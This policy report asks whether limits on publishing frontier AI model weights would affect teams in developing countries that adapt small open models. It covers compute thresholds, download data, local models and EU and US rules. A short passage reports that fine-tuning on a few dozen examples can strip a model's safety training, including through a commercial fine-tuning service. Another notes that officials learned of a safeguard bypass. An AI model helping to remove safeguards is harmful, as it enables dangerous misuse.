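# Would limits on releasing frontier AI model weights affect the models developing countries use?

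## Open weights, small models and limits on frontier releases

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that are learned in training and determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and most models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are open. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed. They run on servers that their developers control, and users pay to send them requests.

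Some researchers and governments want to restrict the release of weights for only the most capable models, known as frontier models. Teams in developing countries build much of their own AI by adapting smaller open models to local languages and tasks. A limit on frontier models might therefore not affect their work at all, depending on where the limit is set and how much small models rely on large ones.

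### From a published model to a local product

An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small dataset to fit the model to a task. A team that wants to add a language often begins with continued pretraining, which is further training on large amounts of raw text. The general-purpose model the team starts from is its base model, whether or not the developer has already trained it to follow instructions. Any model made by modifying another model's weights is a derivative.

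Developers tend to release models in families. For example, Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, according to the LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox*. The largest or most capable model in a family is the flagship. There is no official scale for model size, but models with up to about 10 billion parameters count as small and those with about 10 to 100 billion as mid-sized.

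Alibaba trained and published the Qwen 3 family of models, and the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI set out to teach the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions the 40 or so languages of Uganda. Many of these languages have little digital text or speech available for training. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gathered more by scanning out-of-print books, transcribing radio programmes, aligning Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse, and extending its own collection of 25,000 translated sentences. The team turned this material into raw text for pretraining and examples of instructions with responses. It also paired good answers with bad ones to steer the models away from factual errors and from getting stuck repeating a phrase.

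In 24 of 31 languages, the larger of the two Sunflower models translated more accurately than every alternative the team tried. These are the developers' own tests, and they mainly measure translation, which is easier to score than conversation. Still, Sunflower could do much better than a commercial product. When the team asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, the smaller Sunflower model explained which offices to visit, while the 2025 version of ChatGPT misread the request as a question about kilometres.

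The last step is to run the model on hardware that local people have. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 14 billion parameters take up about 28 gigabytes of memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts that to about 7 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Sunbird publishes compressed copies for offline use where no full GPU (the type of chip that usually runs AI models) is available. It warns in its documentation for *Sunflower 14B GGUF* that three experimental, very heavily compressed formats translate unreliably. The bigger model needs a substantial GPU, or several, to run at full precision, according to the page for Sunbird AI's *Sunflower 32B*.

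Limited access to GPUs is a real barrier to using large models. An essay from Brookings, the Washington research institute, cites a study of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, which found that only 1% had GPUs on their own premises and 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud. The other 95% worked on ordinary laptops or with free online tools. A flagship model's weights are of little direct use to people in that position, whether or not they are published. Crane AI Labs adapted a much smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, to Swahili. It has about a billion parameters. *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*, a promotional piece from Google DeepMind, says the team wanted something that would work offline on low-power devices.

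Once the file is on a local machine, neither Alibaba nor Sunbird can switch it off. Since adapting Qwen 3, Sunbird has adapted a newer Alibaba model in *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* and one of Google's in *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, a preview release for text and speech in 69 African languages. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, gives practical reasons for the move to Gemma. Adapting one of the smaller Gemma models is about as expensive as adapting Qwen 3, but the result needs less computing power and fits on a phone. Developers can also train Gemma on speech, which helps in places where fewer people can read. Sunbird has based each new version of Sunflower on a new release by a large foreign developer.

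### Measuring the size of a training run

Regulators often pick out frontier models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training requires per active parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the error takes about four more.

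If Meta trained the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models on a round 15 trillion tokens each, training the 8-billion-parameter model would have taken 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the 405-billion-parameter model would have taken about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some fifty times as much. A legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, such as the one above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, would fall between these two amounts.

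Training compute depends on active parameters, and many large models use only part of the network for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion of them per token would need 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. This model would have more than twice as many parameters as the 405-billion-parameter model but need less than a tenth of the compute. A limit on size can therefore apply to different models than a limit on compute.

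Local adaptation uses very little compute on this scale. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on a further billion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the compute needed to train the same model on 15 trillion tokens. The formula also omits some compute, such as that used to produce the training data when a developer has a larger model write it.

### Why restrict only the top tier

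The case for restriction is that nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button", because people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. A developer who discovers a flaw can issue a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee anyone downstream will adopt it. Licences are also weak protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

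Built-in safeguards are also easy to remove once a model's weights are published. Fine-tuning, which can teach a model a language such as Acholi, can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks this weakens the case for singling out open models, because closed ones have the same flaw. Researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Gomes is right about the flaw, but OpenAI can close an abuser's account or withdraw the model, while no one can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

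Some open models pose less risk than others. People most fear that models will help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a small translation model offers little help with either. Özcan and colleagues observe that among the ten most downloaded text-generation models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. They argue that one policy should not cover them all. That is the idea behind a frontier-tier threshold, a test of compute, size, rank or capability that is meant to restrict only the most capable models' weights.

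Open models are close enough to the frontier for such a threshold to affect them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the AI Security Institute that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag at about four months. If those figures hold, a capability that alarms testers in a closed model will be available for download within a year. Governments could also restrict releases through export controls rather than safety law, and China has drafted such controls on the weights of large models.

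### Two claims about a frontier limit

Supporters of a frontier limit say it would not restrict small models. Anthropic took a position close to this in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He called instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from startups and universities.

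Amodei proposed mandatory testing before release, which does not in itself limit publication, and he did not spell out what should happen to an open model that fails. But a mandatory test makes little sense unless failure has consequences, so it seems fair to treat his proposal as a limit on publishing frontier models that fail.

Özcan and colleagues are more explicit, proposing a tiered scheme in which open access may remain appropriate for most systems. A frontier model that exceeds defined safety thresholds but has clear scientific value would be released through restricted channels. Credentialed researchers could download it under a verified-access programme, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data, and others could experiment in a "sandbox" without access to the weights. The scheme would not require developers to withdraw existing models. But Özcan and colleagues concede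 that no tier of openness might be safe for some future models, which would leave most of the world without them.

Neither proposal sets a threshold. Amodei does not define "sufficiently capable", and Özcan and colleagues look to government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds. Whether users of small models would be unaffected depends on where those thresholds are set. Even so, Gomes, who opposes restriction, accepts that models small enough to run locally may fall below the thresholds that trigger the heaviest duties in laws like the EU's AI Act.

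Opponents argue that limits on frontier releases weaken the whole open ecosystem. The best-known recent statement of this view is the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, Nvidia organized the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed days after it came out. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural by avoiding premature restrictions on open models", which they say could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They argue that startups, universities and public institutions can build on published models without paying to train their own, and that rivalry among many developers lowers prices. They grant that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but respond that defenders need models as good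 as the attackers'.

The letter provides little evidence about developing countries. It is about American leadership and does not mention them, and many signatories sell chips or cloud services, which open models increase demand for. The signatories also recommend using frontier-scale models for frontier problems and efficient, specialised models for everything else. If that is good advice, most users could do without frontier-scale models, and limits on releasing them would harm those users only if small models depend on large ones in some way. The signatories address this dependence only briefly, when they defend training one model on another's outputs.

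People who work on AI in developing countries make the argument differently. Gomes argues that most countries of the Global South lack the hardware to train advanced models, so downloading smaller versions of models trained by others is one of the few ways around that barrier. He argues that restrictions without an alternative would make these countries more dependent on foreign cloud providers and push some users into unsupervised informal channels. His reasoning is strongest against broad restrictions, and it does not by itself show that a limit on flagship models would make the smaller versions unavailable.

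The Brookings essay discusses a narrow limit, a rule the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 requiring licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted 18 allies, none of them African. The essay acknowledges that the controls covered only advanced models but says they "signal a tightening grip on model-sharing", and it raises the concern that African governments would struggle to qualify for licences later. The department began rescinding the rule that May, so this prediction was never properly tested.

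Both claims can be true, because a law can exempt small models in its text and still change which small models exist, how good they are, or how long the exemption lasts. Developers barred from publishing a flagship might also publish fewer small models, leaving teams like Sunbird's to keep adapting old ones. Limits could also affect distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs or output probabilities of a stronger one (the teacher). Restricting the teacher could make the student worse. Finally, a limit meant for frontier models could come to cover smaller ones because the models change or lawmakers lower the limit, a process called threshold creep.

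## Which models people and organisations in developing countries use

Most people who use AI in developing countries seem to use a chatbot on a foreign company's servers, and many local firms build their products on the same servers. The argument that a frontier limit would spare these countries depends on most AI there running on small or mid-sized open models. That is probably false of AI use as a whole, but much closer to the truth for teams that download weights and run the model themselves, as Sunbird does in Uganda. A limit on publishing weights would affect each of these groups differently, so it helps to know roughly how large each one is.

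### People using chatbots

Chatbot users are almost certainly the largest group of AI model users in developing countries. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), middle-income countries produced over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam among the top users, while low-income countries produced less than 1%. Figures for "developing countries" as a whole therefore mostly reflect use in a few large middle-income countries.

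A smaller share of people use AI in developing countries than in rich ones. ITPro's *Why AI adoption may be lagging in Global South businesses* cites a Microsoft estimate that generative AI use in the Global South was about 10 percentage points lower than in rich countries in the second half of 2025. DESIblitz's *India ranks below nations like El Salvador* gives 2025 rates of 15.7% for India, 10.3% for Pakistan and 7.1% for Bangladesh. But 15.7% of India is well over 100 million people, and all these rates have presumably risen since.

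Some chatbot users use an open-weight model without downloading it. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption reaches record levels in 2025* credits DeepSeek with lowering the cost of access in underserved markets, including in Africa. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but its app sends users' questions to the company's servers. If a law stopped DeepSeek from publishing the weights of its next flagship model, the company could still offer that model through its app.

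### Organisations calling a hosted model

An organisation that wants AI in its own product can download a model or pay to send requests to someone else's through an API (application programming interface). The most direct evidence on this choice is a survey of 244 technology chiefs, developers and founders in India by the venture capital firm Activate. According to Open Source For You's *India Talks Open Source But Runs On Closed AI APIs*, 74% of their deployments used closed Western models through an API, 13% used open models, and 13% used models they had customised or trained themselves. Even if everyone in the last group started from open weights, open models would account for only about a quarter of deployments.

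The Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator, found that 76% of Indian startups build on "open-source technologies", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This statistic is more popular than Activate's, but both can be right, because open-source technologies include programming libraries and databases, and a startup can use plenty of these while sending every customer's question to GPT. Carnegie's next example of Indian openness is the statistics office's adoption of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI to data, which involves no model weights. A Linux Foundation report on India makes a stronger claim than the regulator's, that 76% of startups have built their products with "open source AI".

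The 76% figure is therefore of little use for counting open-weight models. Activate's figures are more useful, but they come from 244 people in the startup world, who cannot represent Indian hospitals or government departments. The government's own translation platform, Bhashini, combines open and proprietary models.

Developers worldwide are keener on open models than Activate's respondents. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. These figures imply that about 40% of all the developers surveyed had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one. They rarely complained about the quality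 of open models, and more often about deploying, scaling and maintaining them, which a hosted service does for its customers. These results are global, and teams with less money for hardware and staff might find the difficulties worse.

The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, surveyed 1,666 companies in emerging markets. About 71% used AI, but most of those were only experimenting with it or using it in limited ways (Nordqvist, 2026, *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI*). This figure measures interest in AI generally and does not show how many deployments use open or closed models.

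The evidence on non-profits is thinner. Kapur and Rosenberg's *Closing the Adoption Gap* draws on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South. It argues that the bigger problem is the gap between what AI can do and what it is actually doing, given scarce resources and weak institutions. Tech To The Rescue's *How social impact organizations use open source AI* explains why charities might prefer open weights, mainly for control over their data and freedom to change supplier, but these reasons don't show how many charities use them.

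Developers can also use open models through an API, and these models are often very large. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used OpenRouter's records of the ten open models that processed the most tokens each month. In June 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 processed up to 75.6% of these models' tokens. By January 2026, DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, and a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, released the month before, had 27.2%.

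Closed models still receive more individual requests than open models. Google receives 28.7% of requests on OpenRouter, and Anthropic and OpenAI together receive about 20%, according to Business Standard's (2026) coverage of Mozilla's report on open-source AI. Open models do more of the long jobs, such as coding, where a single task can use many tokens.

Developers who use large open models through hosting companies are the clearest exception to the idea that a frontier limit would miss developing countries. A developer in Lagos who pays a host to run DeepSeek-R1 depends on a 671-billion-parameter open model that is too large for the office's own computers. If DeepSeek had to keep the weights of its next flagship private, it could still sell access, but independent hosts could not offer the model or compete on price. There seems to be no count of how many developers in developing countries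 are in this position, but Alibaba is looking for such customers. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company sells Qwen through its cloud platform in Southeast Asia and Africa.

### What people download

Teams that run their own models usually get them from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and its logs are the best data on what they choose. Qwen comes first on every measure, but the size of its lead varies by source.

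Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading language models and filtered out suspicious spikes in the older data. They put Qwen at 942 million downloads by March 2026, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama. Alibaba itself reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. Rai compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but the comparison is hardly fair because Alibaba supplied its own number. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) gives about 2 billion measured downloads for Qwen between January and August, which would still be nearly five times Google's total.

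Derivatives are arguably better evidence than downloads, because making one takes some work. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August report, which lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. The total depends a good deal on what counts as a derivative. In *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, published in March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name.

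Lambert and Brand looked at new derivatives each month, excluding copies that users had only repackaged to run locally. Qwen's share of these derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's peaked at 44% and then fell to 11%. A team adapting a model in 2026 is therefore much more likely to start from a Chinese model than one that began in 2024, wherever the team is.

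The size figures support the premise. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion made up a third on their own. They also listed the most downloaded models in each size class as of 23 May 2026:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 |
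| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 68.3 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 37.8 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 |

Small models have an even larger share of downloads in some other counts because those counts include many models that cannot hold a conversation. theCUBE Research reports that, among models whose publishers declare a size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. One of these small models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. It is an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts, and nobody is proposing to restrict it. Lambert and Brand exclude embedding models,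 so their 75% is the better figure for language models.

Hugging Face reports that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The mean overstates how much the typical download grew, because a minority of users moved to much bigger models.

### What the download figures leave out

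Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including requests from bots and from automated tests that fetch the same model every time a programmer changes some code. Testers prefer small models because they load quickly, so these tests inflate the small models' lead. But a company can also download a model once, store it and use it to serve a million customers, and Hugging Face will count one download. Cloud providers that keep their own copies cause the same undercount.

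Developers also release many more small models than large ones. To allow for this, Lambert and Brand devised a measure that compares only the ten most popular models in each size class. Hugging Face reports that, by this measure, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times the downloads of models above 100 billion. Small models still clearly lead, but downloads of large models are far from negligible.

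For this report's purposes, the data are weakest on geography. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models have overtaken American ones, but they classify each model by its developer's headquarters, so a Kenyan developer who downloads Qwen adds one to China's total. The makers are often hard to place too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers 851,000 models and Hugging Face's records from June 2020 to August 2025, found that about half of all downloads were of models produced by individuals and scattered online groups with no clear home country. Some of these people compress other developers' models to run on cheaper hardware, so a team in Kampala may well get its copy of Qwen from a hobbyist.

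Few developers in poorer countries have GPUs, so they probably rely on small models more than the global pattern suggests. But this is an inference from hardware, and the logs do not confirm it.

### Local and national models

The table below lists ten models made in or for particular countries. They vary in region, size and origin but are not a representative sample, so the number of rows of each kind is weak evidence of how common that kind is. The first three rows draw on sources already named. The details in the other seven come from general knowledge, without a cited source, and need checking before anyone relies on them.

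| Model and place | Base model | Parameters | Languages | Known or intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, Uganda | Qwen 3 | 14 and 32 billion | Ugandan languages | Translation and questions, with compressed copies for offline use |
| Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B, Uganda | Gemma 4 | About 2 billion active | 69 African languages | Preview release for text and speech |
| Swahili Gemma, East Africa | Gemma 3 | 1 billion | Swahili | Offline use on low-power devices |
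| UlizaLlama, Kenya | Llama 2 | 7 billion | Swahili | Maternal-health messaging |
| InkubaLM, South Africa | None (trained from scratch) | 0.4 billion | Five African languages | Research and simple language tasks |
| Sarvam-105B, India | None (trained from scratch) | 105 billion | Indian languages | Sarvam's chatbot and API |
| Sahabat-AI, Indonesia | Gemma 2 | 9 billion | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese | Chat services |
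| Typhoon 2, Thailand | Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | Thai | Downloads and a hosted API |
| Latam-GPT, Chile and partners | Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | Spanish, Portuguese | A base for public and local applications |
| Jais, United Arab Emirates | None (trained from scratch) | 13 billion | Arabic, English | Chatbot and downloads |

The last column is the least informative, because a developer's plans for a model are no measure of how many people use it.

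Most of these models fit the premise. They adapt a foreign base model with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and some of their developers have already switched bases. Typhoon 2 and Latam-GPT, which are built on the middle model of the Llama 3.1 family, are larger but still count as mid-sized. A rule restricting only the 405-billion-parameter flagship would not have affected them, provided Meta still published the rest of the family.

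Developers who train models from scratch do not need anyone else to publish a base model, so a foreign limit affects them less in that respect. InkubaLM was trained this way at a very small size, which was a reasonable choice for a handful of languages, although such a small model cannot do very much. Sarvam-105B is the only model in the table above the small and mid-sized range. A limit could affect Sarvam as a publisher if India adopted one, or if the limit counted total parameters and set a low enough threshold.

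National projects like these are expensive, and most countries will not have one. The World Bank thinks most countries may not need to develop their own foundational models and can benefit from adapting existing open ones. Adapting a model would save a great deal of money, but it means relying on models that others release.

### Why teams choose small models

The simplest reason is memory. A model's weights take up roughly:

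memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop and some phones can hold. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes about 1.4 terabytes, or 350 times as much. That is a realistic size for a flagship, since theCUBE Research puts the largest open release from a Chinese developer in the first seven months of 2026 at about 2.78 trillion parameters.

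Holding 1.4 terabytes would take eighteen data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the extra memory used while the model runs. Having few active parameters makes such a model faster and cheaper to run, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold it, because each token may use a different part of the model.

Large models are also slow to download. On a steady 10-megabit-per-second connection, the 4-gigabyte file would take just under an hour and the 1.4-terabyte file about thirteen days. Once the small model is on a device, it works offline, which is a large part of its appeal in rural clinics and schools.

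The World Bank has made a general case for this way of working, which it calls "small AI". *Small AI, big impact*, by two of its senior staff, Sangbu Kim and Christine Zhenwei Qiang, describes tools that run on everyday phones or laptops, need little data and deal with one local problem. Farmers in Kenya use the Nuru app to photograph a diseased leaf and get a diagnosis without constant internet access. Health workers in India screen for tuberculosis on handheld devices without broadband. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works over WhatsApp and costs about $5 per student per year. Kim and Qiang say its pupils gained the equivalent of an extra year of school.

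These are good arguments for small tools, but they are weaker evidence about open language models. An app that recognises leaf disease needs an image classifier, which a limit on frontier language models would not affect. A tutor on WhatsApp needs a connection, and its model runs on a server, where it could be any size and either open or closed. "Small AI" in this sense includes a lot of software unrelated to the dispute over open weights. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* makes the narrower and more relevant point that developers in the Global South have concentrated on smaller, purpose-built models that can outperform large ones in local conditions.

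Weak connections, cheap phones and sensitive data explain better than cost why a team would go to the trouble of running its own model. Tight budgets push some teams towards small local models and others towards very large hosted ones. A small model is cheap to run on a computer the team already owns, but a team with few users may spend even less by paying for each request to a hosted model. In Activate's survey, 60% of respondents spent under $2,400 a month, and Activate concluded that it makes less and less sense for teams like these to invest in their own training hardware.

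Data control matters most to governments and health services. With downloaded weights, a ministry can adapt a model to its own records and run it on machines in the country, under national law. Hugging Face makes this argument to governments, and has an obvious interest in doing so. But as theCUBE Research points out, an organisation that stops relying on an API may still depend on a particular cloud, chip or piece of software.

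### The US order of June 2026

A government can cut off users' access to hosted models whether or not it limits the publication of weights. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension.

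Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, but that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

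The suspension lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored both models the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying exporting the models no longer required a licence. As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

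The practical damage to most users in developing countries was probably small, because they could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. But a local company whose product sent every request to Fable 5 would have had to change the product that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such controls can extend to internal tools and automated agents that pass data to a restricted model, even when no foreign user contacts the model directly.

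A similar order against Alibaba would not have affected Sunflower's users, because the weights were already in Uganda. This is a good reason for a ministry or a clinic to prefer a downloaded model, and it complicates the case for limiting the release of frontier weights. Under such a limit, people could still use the most capable models through hosted services, but a foreign government might withdraw that access at a few hours' notice.

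## Which models each type of threshold catches today

"Frontier model" has no settled definition, so anyone drafting a limit has to choose one. Most choose a fixed amount of training compute, usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Thresholds that high miss all the small and mid-sized models that local teams commonly adapt, but a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP catches some models with only 8 billion parameters. The consequences of crossing a threshold vary widely, but most rules so far require reports or tests and leave the developer free to publish the weights.

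### Five ways to define a frontier model

| Test | What it measures | Who can measure it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | The developer, while outsiders can only estimate | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards |
| Parameter count | Size of the network | Anyone who has the file | Before training |
| Rank | Position among current models on a benchmark or index | Whoever runs the ranking | After training, and again whenever a rival appears |
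| Dangerous capability | Success at tasks such as hacking a network | The developer, a government institute or an outside tester | After training |
| Comparison with public models | Whether the model is more capable than any that people can already download | The same testers | Just before release |

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can predict it before spending any money. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give two ways to estimate it in an annex. One starts from the model's architecture, as the standard formula does. The other multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. A thousand GPUs that could each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a month would take a hundred thousand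 of them.

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though, which is a problem even for people who want very strict limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. They say they set their limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

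Parameter count is easier to check, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. The preamble to the EU AI Act treats a billion parameters as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission later turned this into a compute figure of 10²³ FLOP, roughly the amount needed to train a billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. However, a count of total parameters doesn't show how many are active.

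Unlike a fixed number, a top-ten ranking always catches ten models, whether or not any of them is dangerous. The EU's legal test for its highest tier works partly like a ranking, since it covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, points out that the Commission has wide discretion in deciding which models meet it. A small general-purpose model is very unlikely to meet it, as long as the comparison includes models of every size.

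Capability tests come closest to measuring what people are worried about, but they happen after the developer has paid for training, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. A small model could fail one if it had been trained for a dangerous speciality. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

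Some proposals combine tests. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put a system in its middle tier if the final training run used at least 10²⁴ FLOP. The "high-concern" tier above it covered systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier. In *RTFB*, a blog post reviewing the bill, Zvi thought 10²⁴ was too low. China's draft export controls apply three tests.

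The argument for basing a threshold on comparison with public models is that keeping a model's weights private achieves little if people can already download something as good. Small models should pass easily, since a bigger open model is nearly always more capable. But the threshold would rise each time someone not covered by the rule published a stronger model.

Drafters can also add a test of the developer's size. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that such a test avoids some of the serious objections to regulating by model or by use. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* combines computing power, computing cost and test results with the developer's revenue and research spending, and exempts start-ups. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's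 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A test like this would exempt Sunbird, whatever model it trained, but not Alibaba or Google, whose models Sunbird adapts.

### What the rules require above each line

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold of any major law now in force in Europe or the United States. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Its developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two requirements. Qwen 3's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify, but Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't, because companies with very large numbers of users must ask Meta for permission.

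The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Models with open licences are not exempt from these duties. The developer can try to show that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or its number of business users.

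None of this forbids publication. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, that would stop new downloads from official sources but would not remove existing copies.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The model must also be designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the state requires developers to have safety frameworks and internal governance, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a model. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law allows developers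 that meet these requirements to publish their models' weights.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared American draft laws and found that high compute thresholds are common.

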